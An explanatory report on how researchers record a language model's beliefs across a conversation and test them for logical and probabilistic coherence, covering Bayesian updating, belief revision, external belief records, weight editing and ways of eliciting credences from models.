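# Tracking a language model's beliefs across a conversation and checking them for coherence

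## What a belief state is and what coherence requires

Belief tracking for a language model means recording what the model accepts as true at each point in a conversation, and how strongly, then checking whether those recorded beliefs fit the evidence and one another. Most of these checks are older than language models and come from probability theory and formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that builds mathematical models of belief. Language models are unusual subjects for these checks, but in one way they are more convenient than people, because a researcher can copy a conversation, ask the copy a question and then delete it without affecting the original.

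In this report, a model's belief is whatever elicitation yields. Elicitation is any procedure that gets a model to reveal what it accepts, such as a question, a bet or a request for a probability. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call this revealed belief in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), and they admit that it breaks down for a model that has learned to answer contrary to what it believes. This definition assumes nothing about minds and requires less than the everyday sense of belief, which Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe in *Belief* (2025) as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Philosophers still disagree over whether models have beliefs in the everyday sense, but the coherence checks don't depend on the answer.

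### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It receives a stretch of text that typically holds some instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. The network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, in which each position takes in information from the positions before it. At the last position the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

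$$P(\text{next token is } i \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A sampling program picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The calculation and sampling repeat several hundred times to produce a long reply.

Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that govern its calculations, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one turn to the next (a turn is one message to the model and its reply). OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless", so a program continues a conversation by sending the earlier messages again along with the new one. If a model accepts something at turn ten that it rejected at turn two, the cause is therefore either the added text or chance in the sampling. An instance is a trained model together with the particular text in its context window,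 and two instances of one model can differ considerably in what they accept. The context window has a limit, and OpenAI counts input, output and reasoning tokens towards it. Weights stay fixed in current practice, but this could change. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model adjusts its own weights.

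A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, in a whole statement. A model's next-token probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next in a text, so, as Hofweber and colleagues explain, they can't be read directly as credences. After the words "the fault is in the", a model might give "battery" a probability of 0.2 merely because "main", "power" and "circuit" are also natural continuations. Deriving credences from token probabilities requires some further procedure.

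### Three ways to write down a belief state

A belief state is what researchers take a model to accept at a given point in a conversation. They represent it as a set of accepted statements, a set of live hypotheses or a probability distribution. A small repair problem illustrates all three representations. It comes from a benchmark that Xu, Xu and colleagues built to test how models handle accumulating evidence (*When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, 2026), but has three possible faults instead of the original eleven.

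A circuit has a battery and a switch on its main line. The line then splits into two parallel branches, one of which has a resistor, R1. Exactly one part is faulty: the battery is dead, the switch is stuck open, or R1 has burned out. A meter on the main line reads zero current. A dead battery or an open switch would produce that reading, but a burned-out R1 would not, because current could still flow through the other branch. Then a meter across the battery shows a voltage, which rules out a dead battery.

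| | Accepted statements | Live hypotheses | Credences (battery, switch, R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | "Exactly one of the three parts is faulty" | battery, switch, R1 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 |
| Main current is zero | adds "R1 is intact" | battery, switch | 0.60, 0.40, 0 |
| Battery shows a voltage | adds "The battery works" and "The switch is stuck open" | switch | 0, 1, 0 |

The starting credences are made up; a real technician might take them from repair records.

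A standard idea in formal epistemology connects the columns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes a proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true. For example, "The fault is on the main line" is the set containing the dead battery and the open switch. We can therefore use the credences to list the live hypotheses (those above zero), and use the live hypotheses to list the accepted statements (those true in every live hypothesis). We can't recover the credences from the live hypotheses, because a list of two hypotheses doesn't show whether one is likelier than the other.

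Live hypotheses suit closed puzzles, where a program can work out the correct set after every turn and compare it with the model's. Xu and colleagues use them this way. Accepted statements suit open conversation, where nobody can list the possibilities in advance. Credences suit situations where evidence is rarely conclusive.

A researcher who counts a statement as accepted whenever its credence exceeds one half can end up accepting statements that contradict what is already known. At the start of the repair, "the battery is not dead" has a credence of 0.55, "the switch is not stuck" 0.70 and "R1 is not burned out" 0.75. All three pass, and together they contradict the statement that one part is faulty. The credences are coherent, so the contradiction comes from the cutoff. Raising the cutoff can prevent this contradiction, but the same problem arises when more parts are suspect. The Stanford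 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several incompatible accounts of how full belief relates to degrees of belief.

### Coherence at one time

For accepted statements, coherence at one time means logical consistency, so it must be possible for all of them to be true together. Many theories also require closure, which means accepting everything that follows from the statements one accepts. No person manages that, but Isaac Levi defended the idealisation by treating the set of accepted statements as what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have noticed.

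The counterpart for credences is probabilistic coherence, which requires that all the stated numbers fit at least one probability distribution over the possibilities. In the repair problem, this means that no credence is negative, that the credences in the three faults sum to 1, and that the credence in "battery or switch" equals the sum of the credences in each. A model that gives 0.45 to "the battery is dead" and 0.70 to "the battery is not dead" is incoherent, because those two credences must also sum to 1. Someone who bets at incoherent credences can be made to lose money whatever happens, a result that goes back to Bruno de Finetti. A bundle check tests whether a model's answers to a finite set of questions, called the bundle, are coherent together.

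Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence requirements apply to language models trained for truthfulness, because the world contains no contradictions and a system that aims at the truth about it has a reason to avoid them. They accept that the requirements don't apply to models trained only to predict text, since the training text is full of contradictions and a model that reproduced it faithfully would reproduce those too. Their argument depends on training that really does reward truth, and they concede that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Whatever the training aimed at, users have a simpler reason to care about coherence, because when two answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.

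### Coherence over time

The numbers in the table's last column also have to change in the right way. Bayes' rule gives the standard answer. In words: the credence in a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equals the credence before, multiplied by how probable the hypothesis made the evidence, and divided by how probable the evidence was overall. In symbols, for a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$:

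$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

$P(H)$ is the prior and $P(H \mid E)$ is the posterior. A dead battery or an open switch would make the zero-current reading certain, and a burned-out R1 would make it impossible, so $P(E) = 0.45 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.75$. The posterior is $0.45/0.75 = 0.60$ for a dead battery and $0.30/0.75 = 0.40$ for an open switch. The dead battery is still 1.5 times as likely as the open switch, because both predict the reading equally well. These posteriors become the priors for the voltage reading, which rules out a dead battery and raises the probability of an open switch to 1.

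The formula relates credences that someone holds at one time. Conditionalization is the separate principle that someone who becomes certain of $E$, and of nothing stronger, should adopt $P(H \mid E)$ as their new credence in $H$. Richard Jeffrey's variant covers evidence that falls short of certainty. If the display is dim and the technician is only 90% sure that it showed zero, the new credences are an average of what each reading would have warranted, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. That gives the battery 0.54, the switch 0.36 and R1 0.10. A similar update seems right for a model whose user is reporting a reading from memory.

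A step check applies after a single turn and compares the new belief state with the evidence or with the previous state. It needs a clear notion of evidence. Hofweber and colleagues doubted in 2024 that language models had one, arguing that without perception it was hard to make sense of Bayesian updating for them at all. Xu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by stipulating that, in their puzzles, meter readings count as evidence and remarks such as a user's hunch about the answer do not. Ordinary conversation has no such rule, and a user's hunch is sometimes informative.

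Conditionalization also assumes that nobody forgets anything or comes to doubt an earlier belief. Under this rule, no later evidence can raise a credence that has reached zero. If a reading turns out to be faulty, the technician has to return to the starting credences and redo the updates without it.

Belief revision theory, whose classic source is *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985), deals directly with such retractions for accepted statements. Let $B$ be the set of accepted statements and $Cn$ mean "all the logical consequences of". Expansion adds a statement and whatever follows: $B + \alpha = Cn(B \cup \{\alpha\})$. Contraction, $B \div \alpha$, gives up $\alpha$ and enough other statements that the rest no longer imply it. Revision, $B * \alpha$, adds a statement that may contradict $B$ while changing $B$ as little as possible. It can be defined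 as contraction by the statement's negation, followed by expansion by the statement: $B * \alpha = (B \div \neg\alpha) + \alpha$. Suppose the technician learns, after both readings, that the meter on the main line had a loose lead and that current does flow there. Contraction removes "the main current is zero", along with "the switch is stuck open" and "R1 is intact", which would imply it again. Expansion by "current flows" then yields "R1 has burned out". This choice does not follow from logic alone, because the technician could have kept "the switch is stuck open" and dropped the principle that an open switch stops the current. Ranking that principle above the diagnosis requires something other than logic.

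### Coherent and wrong

Credences can meet all of these conditions and still be wrong. A technician who is convinced that switches never fail might start with credences of 0.60 that the battery has failed, 0 that the switch has and 0.40 that R1 has. The main current then reads zero, and Bayes' rule raises the credence for the battery to 1. The credences are coherent before and after the reading, and the update is correct, but the switch has actually failed. When the battery then shows a voltage, a reading to which the technician's credences give probability zero, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

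The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy, or closeness to the truth. It is the sum, over all the statements, of the squared difference between the credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so a lower score is better. The technician's final credences of 1, 0 and 0 are coherent but score 2, the worst possible score for coherent credences over three rival faults. An apprentice who gives 0.2 to the battery, 0.9 to the switch and 0.2 to R1 is incoherent, because the credences sum to 1.3, but scores only 0.09.

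The apprentice's credences are still less accurate than they could be. Hofweber and colleagues draw on a theorem James Joyce published in 1998, which says that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that score better whatever the truth is. Here, credences of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 score 0.03 better than the apprentice's whichever part has failed. The theorem is the main argument for coherence that does not rely on betting. Aaron Bronfman objected that different measures of accuracy recommend different replacements, so a change that improves accuracy by one measure can reduce it by another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply by Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew, who give conditions that rule out all measures except quadratic scores, which include the Brier score.

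Calibration is a match between credences and frequencies over many cases. Of all the statements to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 0.7, about seven in ten turn out true. Suppose that in one workshop 45% of faulty circuits have a dead battery, 30% a stuck switch and 25% a burned-out R1. A manager who quotes those figures for every circuit, without ever picking up a meter, is perfectly calibrated and perfectly coherent. The manager's Brier score averages about 0.65, where anyone who took both readings would score 0. (Xu and colleagues use "belief calibration failure" differently, for any failure to match the evidence when there is nothing to distract the model.)

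Testers need the right answers to measure a model's accuracy, and they need the right answers to a great many questions to measure its calibration. They can check coherence from the model's replies alone, so it appeals to people who want to test a model on questions nobody has settled.

### What the user wants and what a character thinks

Two other lines of research share this vocabulary. In one, designers of booking assistants use "belief state" for a program's running estimate of what the user wants, and call updating it "dialogue state tracking". In an example from *An Improved, Strong Baseline for Pre-Trained Large Language Models* (Steindl, Kestler and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a hotel with free wifi and then for a booking for three people for two nights from Friday. The model fills in a form: type hotel, internet yes, people 3, nights 2, day Friday. The form can be right or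 wrong about what the user wants, but a model could fill it in correctly without accepting or rejecting any claim about hotels.

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes. In its short stories, two characters in a busy restaurant each fill an opaque container, and a model is asked what one of them believes the other's container holds. Suppose Carla fills hers with coffee and Bob cannot see it. The right answer about Bob's belief is "unknown", but a model that has read the story should itself accept that the container holds coffee, and should say so if asked only about the container. The two answers are coherent because only the one about the coffee reports the model's own belief state. A check that treated both as the model's own beliefs would find contradictions in any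 model that understood the story.

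## Where a model's beliefs are stored and how they are revised

A language model's beliefs can be stored in the text of the conversation, in a record that a separate program keeps, or in the network's weights. Correcting a belief in one place doesn't automatically correct it in the others. If a user convinces a chatbot that a meter was faulty, the correction is in the text of that conversation, but the next user starts with the same weights as before.

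### The conversation text

If a model in the repair problem says at turn three that the battery is dead, at turn four it computes a new answer from the whole transcript rather than looking up its earlier one. The transcript includes that earlier statement along with the meter readings, so the statement serves as evidence for later answers, whether or not it was right. If the model never wrote a choice down, there is little to keep its later answers consistent with that choice.

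Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) found in *BeliefBank* that putting a model's earlier answers in front of a new question can make its answer better or worse. Their question-answering model answered that a swallow has gills, but it corrected this when the question was preceded by its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. The model had also answered, wrongly, that a poodle is not a mammal. With that answer in front of the question, it answered that a poodle is not a dog, though it had answered correctly without the reminder.

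Models can also fail to use what the transcript contains. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) studied this with the game of 20 Questions. One model tries to identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing, and a second model, which knows the target, answers yes or no. The questioner's belief state is the set of hypotheses it still considers possible. A quick way to get that set is to show the model the questions and answers so far and ask for candidates that fit, but some of the candidates it gives don't fit. After learning that the target was male and associated with civil rights or social justice, GPT-4o-mini listed fifteen people, including Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, who are both women. The candidates also lacked variety. In 200 independent draws after two questions, a few famous names such as Vincent van Gogh accounted for most of the probability. Both problems got worse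 as the game went on.

The numbers behind the candidates are incoherent too. Let $\theta$ be a hypothesis, such as "the target is Elvis Presley", and $y$ an answer, such as "yes, an artist". Probability theory requires

$$P(\theta)\,P(y \mid \theta) = P(y)\,P(\theta \mid y),$$

because both sides are the probability that $\theta$ and $y$ are true together. A language model that generates the hypothesis first and then the answer generally implies a different joint probability from one that generates them in the opposite order. Anyone who wants a single belief state has to decide which of the model's numbers to trust.

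Choudhury and colleagues rely on the model's estimates of $P(y \mid \theta)$, the probability of an answer given a hypothesis. They use the transcript only to generate candidates, prompting the model for varied batches. For each candidate, the model estimates how likely each recorded answer would be if that candidate were the target. A program discards any candidate that makes a recorded answer too unlikely, removes duplicates and gives the rest equal credence. This weighting is crude, since a hypothesis that barely passes counts as much as one that fits perfectly, but the filter does remove Rosa Parks. The program then chooses the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty about the target most, and keeps the candidates that fit the answer for the next turn.

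With this filter, GPT-4o identified 93 of 100 animals, compared with 25 using the unfiltered candidates. It identified 45 when simply asked for an informative next question, without any explicit belief state, so for GPT-4o an unreliable belief state was worse than none. Mistral-Large showed the opposite, identifying 53 with unfiltered candidates and 33 without a belief state. Filtering helped all six models in all three versions of the game, but these models date from 2024, and newer ones may need the filter less. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the transcript alone worked poorly because good questions ask about very different things, which makes the answers hard to combine, and because nothing in the training data reveals which target a particular user has in mind.

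### A record outside the model

A program can compare claims more easily when they are stored in a list than when they are scattered through a transcript. Kassner and colleagues built such a list, the BeliefBank, because question-answering models readily contradicted themselves. In one transcript, a model accepted that oxygen is colourless and then gave its colour as blue. It also named oxygen as the gas that plants produce, but gave the colour of that gas as green.

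Their system works as follows:

1. A batch of statements arrives, such as "a poodle is a dog". The model answers yes or no to each and reports a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. A program stores every answer as a statement, a label (true or false) and a weight, which is the model's confidence.
3. The program looks up the rules that connect the stored statements. Each rule has a weight of its own. "If X is a dog, X has a tail" might have 0.8.
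4. A solver searches for the set of labels with the lowest total penalty and writes those labels into the record. Later batches can change them again.
5. Before the model answers a new question, the program picks the three stored beliefs about the same animal or plant that would clash most strongly with a yes or a no, and puts them in front of the question.

The penalty in step 4 has two parts, one for overruling the model and one for breaking rules:

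$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{flipped answers}} w_i \;+ \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{broken rules}} v_j$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of an answer and $v_j$ is the weight of a rule. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the model's confidence counts relative to the rules, and is tuned on separate data. This is a weighted MaxSAT problem, for which efficient solvers already existed.

Suppose the model accepts "a poodle is a dog" at 0.9 and rejects "a poodle is a mammal" at 0.55, while the rule "dogs are mammals" has a weight of 0.8. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the solver compares four options:

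| Option | Penalty for flipped answers | Penalty for the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both answers alone | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accept "a poodle is a mammal" | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Reject "a poodle is a dog" | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Flip both answers | 1.45 | 0 | 1.45 |

The repair with the lowest penalty is to accept that a poodle is a mammal. Without a solver, the reminder "a poodle is not a mammal" had pushed the model towards the third option. The solver can also leave a contradiction in place. If the model had rejected "a poodle is a mammal" with a confidence of 0.85, keeping both answers would have had the lowest penalty.

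Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules. On its own, the model accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Its F1 score, which combines those two percentages, was 69.3. Feeding relevant beliefs back into the questions raised the score to 79.5, the solver alone raised it to 85.8, and the two together raised it to 86.6. With the solver, the answers satisfied about 95% of the rules that applied to them.

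These gains depended heavily on the rules. Most of the rules came from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and the researchers removed the false ones by hand, so the solver added accurate information that the model's answers did not reflect. The solver still made mistakes sometimes. The model had correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but rats have tails and catch mice, and each of these facts counted weakly in favour of "cat". Together, such facts outweighed the model's answer, and the solver changed it to say that a rat is a cat. To illustrate with invented numbers, three rules weighted at 0.35 each would outweigh an answer held at 0.9.

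Two successors to BeliefBank reduced the need for ready-made constraints. ConCoRD (2022) took its constraints from a second model that classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. REFLEX (2023) had a model generate statements that bear on each candidate answer, then searched for the best consistent set. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) built a similar procedure for comparison in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, using Llama-2-7B to generate the implications and contradictions. It classified 77.7% of a set of factual claims correctly, against 71.7% for ordinary prompting. This improvement is smaller than BeliefBank's, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

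In more recent systems, the model often writes the record itself. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that estimates the probability of future events by searching the web for up to ten steps. At each step, the model writes down a probability, its level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. It then chooses its next search, and the program adds this record and the search results to the context. No solver checks the entries, and the model writes each new probability itself after reading the old entry and the new results.

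Murphy compared this agent with an otherwise identical one that kept no belief state, on about 400 questions. Forecasts were scored with the Brier Index, which gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always forecasting 0.5. The written belief state raised the score by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4, which could be chance. Murphy doesn't know why the models differ. One clue is that with a written state, repeated runs of the two Gemini models agreed much more closely on prediction-market questions, while GPT-5.4's runs did not. In a smaller test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the program discarded older history and kept only the latest belief state, action and result, without measurably reducing accuracy. The written state may therefore contain most of the information needed for forecasting.

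A model's written credence can evidently lag behind what it would conclude if it had to commit itself. One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent's credence started at 0.50, fell to 0.05 after a first search, and rose to 0.65 when it found the executive order that renamed the gulf. It stayed there for seven more steps, then dropped to 0.28 when the agent submitted its forecast, without any new search results. According to Murphy, the model had only then connected two earlier signs that the site used static maps, which would have to be redrawn by hand. The site didn't make the change in time.

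Murphy also tried taking the arithmetic away from the model. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the answer were yes, $r_t(1)$, and if it were no, $r_t(0)$. A program then applied a version of Bayes' rule in which each piece of evidence adds to the log-odds of the credence $b$, $\operatorname{logit} b = \log\frac{b}{1-b}$:

$$\operatorname{logit} b_T = \operatorname{logit} b_0 + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{r_t(1) + 0.5}{r_t(0) + 0.5}$$

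The factor $\alpha$ shrinks each contribution because search results often repeat one another. With $\alpha = 0.35$, ratings of 8 and 3 would move a credence of 0.50 to about 0.58. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7, while the model's own free-form updates scored 70.4 on the same evidence. The ratings may be at fault, since Bayes' rule can't give good posteriors from bad likelihoods.

A separate program can also keep the record. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) grades conversations with a program that builds a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them, during the conversation. After each turn, a language model extracts claims such as "skipping breakfast – slows – metabolism". The program adds them to the graph, merging names that mean nearly the same, and compares each new claim with older ones about the same thing. It looks for negations, opposites ("increases"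 and "reduces"), conflicting numbers and second values for properties that allow only one. If the assistant later says that skipping breakfast has no effect on metabolic rate, the program reports the two conflicting claims, the type of conflict and a confidence of 0.95.

A user may legitimately change an earlier claim. For example, a user asks the assistant to change a coffee company's slogan from "Morning Spark: Fueling your day" to "Morning Spark: Relax and unwind". A brand has one slogan, so the two claims conflict. The program detects the request in the user's message, finds the old claim it targets and leaves that claim out of the comparison for this turn. The old slogan stays in the graph. In belief revision theory, this is a temporary contraction. Only the user can trigger it, so if the assistant corrects its own mistake unprompted, the program still treats the correction as a contradiction.

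On long conversations, the program's scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o acting as a judge with the full history. The direct evidence on contradictions is more limited. Shil and Samui report an average F1 of 79.8 for the program and 60.4 for GPT-4o, but they tested only six conversations, which they wrote to exercise the program's own detectors. The detectors also raise false alarms. In a worked example from the paper, the assistant says that carbohydrates are the preferred fuel source. This contradicts nothing said earlier, but it lowers the turn's logic score to 0.55, which is low enough that the program's rules would fail the turn.

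### The weights

What a model learns from training examples is stored in its weights, and a change to the weights shows up in every later conversation. The weights contain no separate entry for each fact, so an edit meant for one belief can disturb others. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) measured how far this disturbance goes in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* To correct a model that denies "a viper is a vertebrate", they adjusted its weights until the answer changed, using either ordinary training steps or a second network that had learned to produce such edits. They then tested the model on other statements. Its answers to "vipers are vertebrates" and "a viper has a brain" should agree with the edit, while its answers to "a viper is venomous" and "Chile is a country" should stay the same.

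The edits nearly always changed the target statement. Statements that followed from it were correct only 72% to 76% of the time, and this fell to between 49% and 61% after ten edits in a row. The edits did more damage to neighbouring facts. In a question set about people, the best editing method left only 48% of answers on other facts about the same person unchanged after one edit, and 7% after ten. Repeated edits did so much damage partly because the editing network had been trained on single edits. In another question set, almost none of the corrections remained after ten edits when the network was trained on single edits, compared with 88% when it was trained on runs of ten.

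Hase and colleagues also drew belief graphs, which show how a model's beliefs depend on one another. They took 10,444 factual claims, edited the model to reverse its verdict on one, and drew an arrow from that claim to every other claim whose verdict changed. They then restored the model and repeated the process for the next claim. The graph had 1.88 million arrows, so an average edit changed about 180 other verdicts. The researchers saw no reason why particular claims were connected. The dependencies also didn't always carry through as they should. When editing A changed B and editing B changed C, editing A changed C only two-thirds of the time. These models had about 100 million weights, far fewer than current ones, so the figures are best treated as historical.

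Editing tests depend on a judgement about what an edit should change. For example, Mary Good's awards include a place in the Arkansas Women's Hall of Fame. Hase and colleagues treat where she studied as independent of her awards, so a good edit to the awards should leave that answer alone. The two facts are logically independent, but an Arkansas honour makes it somewhat more likely that she studied at the University of Arkansas, and a careful reasoner who learned that she had never received it might well lower that credence. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and three co-authors, 2024) argues that model editing is a form of belief revision and inherits its unsolved problems, including how to label facts that make one another more likely without implying one another. Until testers settle such cases, some of the changes they count as damage may be reasonable revisions.

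When the implications are clear, a developer can train the model on them directly, as in Deductive Closure Training (Akyürek et al., 2024). The method starts with a seed statement from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model writes statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it, and estimates the probability of each. A program then labels each statement true or false, choosing the set of labels with the highest product of probabilities among those consistent with the implications and contradictions. The developer then trains the model on the result.

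A model might give the seed "broccoli is the colour of the sky" a probability of 0.6, its implication "the sky is green" 0.2, and the contradicting statement "the sky is blue" 0.9. If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, so the product is $0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.012$. If the seed is false, the other two statements can take their more likely values, which gives $0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.288$. The second product is larger, so the program marks the seed false even though the model gave it 0.6. When a seed comes from a trusted source, developers fix it as true and discard whatever conflicts with it.

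Llama-2-7B improved from 71.7% to 83.5% on the set of factual claims when it used seeds it had written itself. Without the consistency step it reached 77.5%, so that step contributed about half of the gain.

Akyürek and colleagues also tested whether a model that learns a new fact revises related ones. A model that learns that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as prime minister, for example, should also name a different person as the prime minister's wife. After ordinary training on ten such edits, Llama-2-7B correctly answered 0.7% of the questions about their consequences. The best version of Deductive Closure Training, which first had the model recall related facts, reached 41.7%. With a thousand edits, ordinary training reached 4.1% and the best version of Deductive Closure Training reached 15.4%. The model often missed even trivial implications. After ordinary training on sentences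 that name a celebrity's parent, it could name the parent of a given celebrity 95.3% of the time but the child of a given parent only 2.2% of the time. Deductive Closure Training raised the second figure to 48.3% but lowered the first.

### Whose beliefs a corrected record expresses

When the solver changes the entry for "a poodle is a mammal" to true, the network's weights stay the same, so its answer in a fresh conversation will still be no. Kassner and colleagues therefore attribute the beliefs in the BeliefBank to the overall system, which includes the language model. That seems right, and the system also includes some human judgement, since people vetted the rules and labelled the facts that the researchers used to set the rules' weights. So a high consistency score for the BeliefBank is not evidence that the network is consistent.

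The attribution changes once the program puts an entry before a question, because the entry is then part of a particular instance's context. If the instance answers in line with the entry, it accepts the entry in the sense of revealed belief. Murphy's forecasting agent puts entries that the model wrote into the context at every step, so its record is a fairly direct report of what the instance accepts. In *SKG-Eval*, by contrast, the assistant never sees the graph. The graph lists the assistant's commitments, much as Isaac Levi understood a set of accepted statements, and the assistant may have lost track of many of them.

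Deductive Closure Training goes furthest, because it trains the outcome of a consistency calculation into the model's weights, so every new instance starts from it, though the transfer is only partial. Akyürek and colleagues gave the model pairs of similar claims, only one of them true, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The model accepted both claims in 34.4% of the pairs before training and in 19.2% afterwards.

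## Asking a model what it believes

The credences we measure in a model depend on how we measure them. Researchers can read the probabilities the model gives to possible answer words, ask it for a number, or infer a credence from its choices.

### The yes/no ratio

Suppose a researcher asks the model in the repair problem whether the battery is dead. The model gives the token "yes" a probability of 0.42 and "no" a probability of 0.28. The other 0.30 goes to openings such as "It" and "Probably". The yes/no ratio leaves those out:

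$$\text{credence} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})} = \frac{0.42}{0.42 + 0.28} = 0.60$$

Hofweber and colleagues propose this ratio as a practical approximation. They argue that 0.42 alone is too low, because a model can also agree by answering "yeah" or "indeed", or avoid the question for reasons unrelated to doubt. Their full definition adds up the probabilities of all the ways to assent, does the same for dissent, and then takes the same ratio. The definition excludes replies such as "I am quite sure that it is", so that a tester can check separately whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence.

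The ratio doesn't show how rarely a model answers at all, so probabilities of 0.0042 and 0.0028 would also give 0.60. The definition also doesn't force the credences in a statement and its negation to sum to 1, because each comes from a separate question. We can therefore test the model's coherence by checking whether they do.

Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons before it answers, because the final token may only repeat what the reasoning has already settled. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, interrupted a model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move in a maze-like grid. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. A token probability near 1 may therefore be a poor measure of how uncertain the model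 was when it started.

### Rotated options

If a question has several possible answers, a researcher can label them with letters and read the probabilities of the letters. Models often favour a particular position in the list, whatever answer it holds. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, correct for this by asking a question with $K$ options $K$ times, moving every option along one place each time, and averaging:

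$$\hat{p}(o_i) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} P_j(o_i)$$

Here $P_j(o_i)$ is the probability of the letter that stands for option $o_i$ in arrangement $j$. Suppose a model predicting a coin flip gives heads 0.70 when heads is option A and 0.50 when it is option B. The average is 0.60, so position A added 0.10 to that average.

The correction is exact if each position adds a fixed amount to the probability of any option placed there. The probabilities sum to 1 in every arrangement, so the fixed amounts must sum to 0, and they cancel because each option receives each amount once. Five options need five queries, while trying every order would take 120. But the assumption can't hold close to 0 or 1, since an option with a probability of 0.95 can't gain 0.10.

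If the letters together receive less than 0.01 of the probability, Samanta and colleagues' program records equal credences and flags the result. Anyone who ignored the flag would mistake a model that wasn't answering for one that was undecided. A fixed list also omits possibilities that its designer didn't think of.

### A stated probability

The easiest method is to ask the model how likely a statement is to be true, as a number between 0 and 1. This works for any chatbot and any statement, but the numbers tend to be too extreme. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) put 300 prediction-market questions to five models and measured their expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, though the two were right about equally often (69% and 65%). According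 to *Position* (2026), reinforcement learning can make calibration worse.

A model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated and still match what the model accepts, just as an overconfident forecaster can be sincere. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives more direct evidence on whether it does match. On short factual questions, GPT-4o's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in about 60% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. A measure based on token probabilities reached 74%. Stated confidence was much better, at 82%, at separating the questions GPT-4o answered from those it declined. It therefore seems to reflect willingness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right.

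The procedure can also affect the result. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites work in which changing only the procedure could reverse a calibration comparison in six of the twelve configurations tested.

### A choice or a bet

A researcher can also offer the model a bet and work backwards. If the bet gains $r$ points when a statement is true and loses one point when it is false, someone with credence $p$ expects to gain $pr - (1-p)$ points. That is positive when

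$$p > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

A model that accepts a gain of 4 points but declines a gain of 2 has a credence between 0.20 and 0.33, if it values points and is indifferent to risk. If it dislikes risk, its credence could be higher.

Experimenters can pay people according to how their bets turn out. But it is hard to give a model an incentive it has reason to take seriously, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a small experiment with an invented currency, did little to persuade the models that the currency mattered. In a few runs, the models bet more than they had.

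### Asking without changing the conversation

Asking about a belief in the middle of a conversation adds to the transcript, so it can change later replies. A model that has just put the battery at 0.60 may stick to that figure.

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports an effect of this kind. The researchers told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models stood by them. A consistent model should stand by its answers more often when its confidence is higher, and the researchers scored how well models fit this pattern from −1 to +1. Adding an instruction to end each answer with a percentage confidence raised the score by an average of 0.19 across three open models when confidence was measured as the share of 100 sampled answers that agreed with the model's main answer. The score barely changed when confidence was measured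 with token probabilities.

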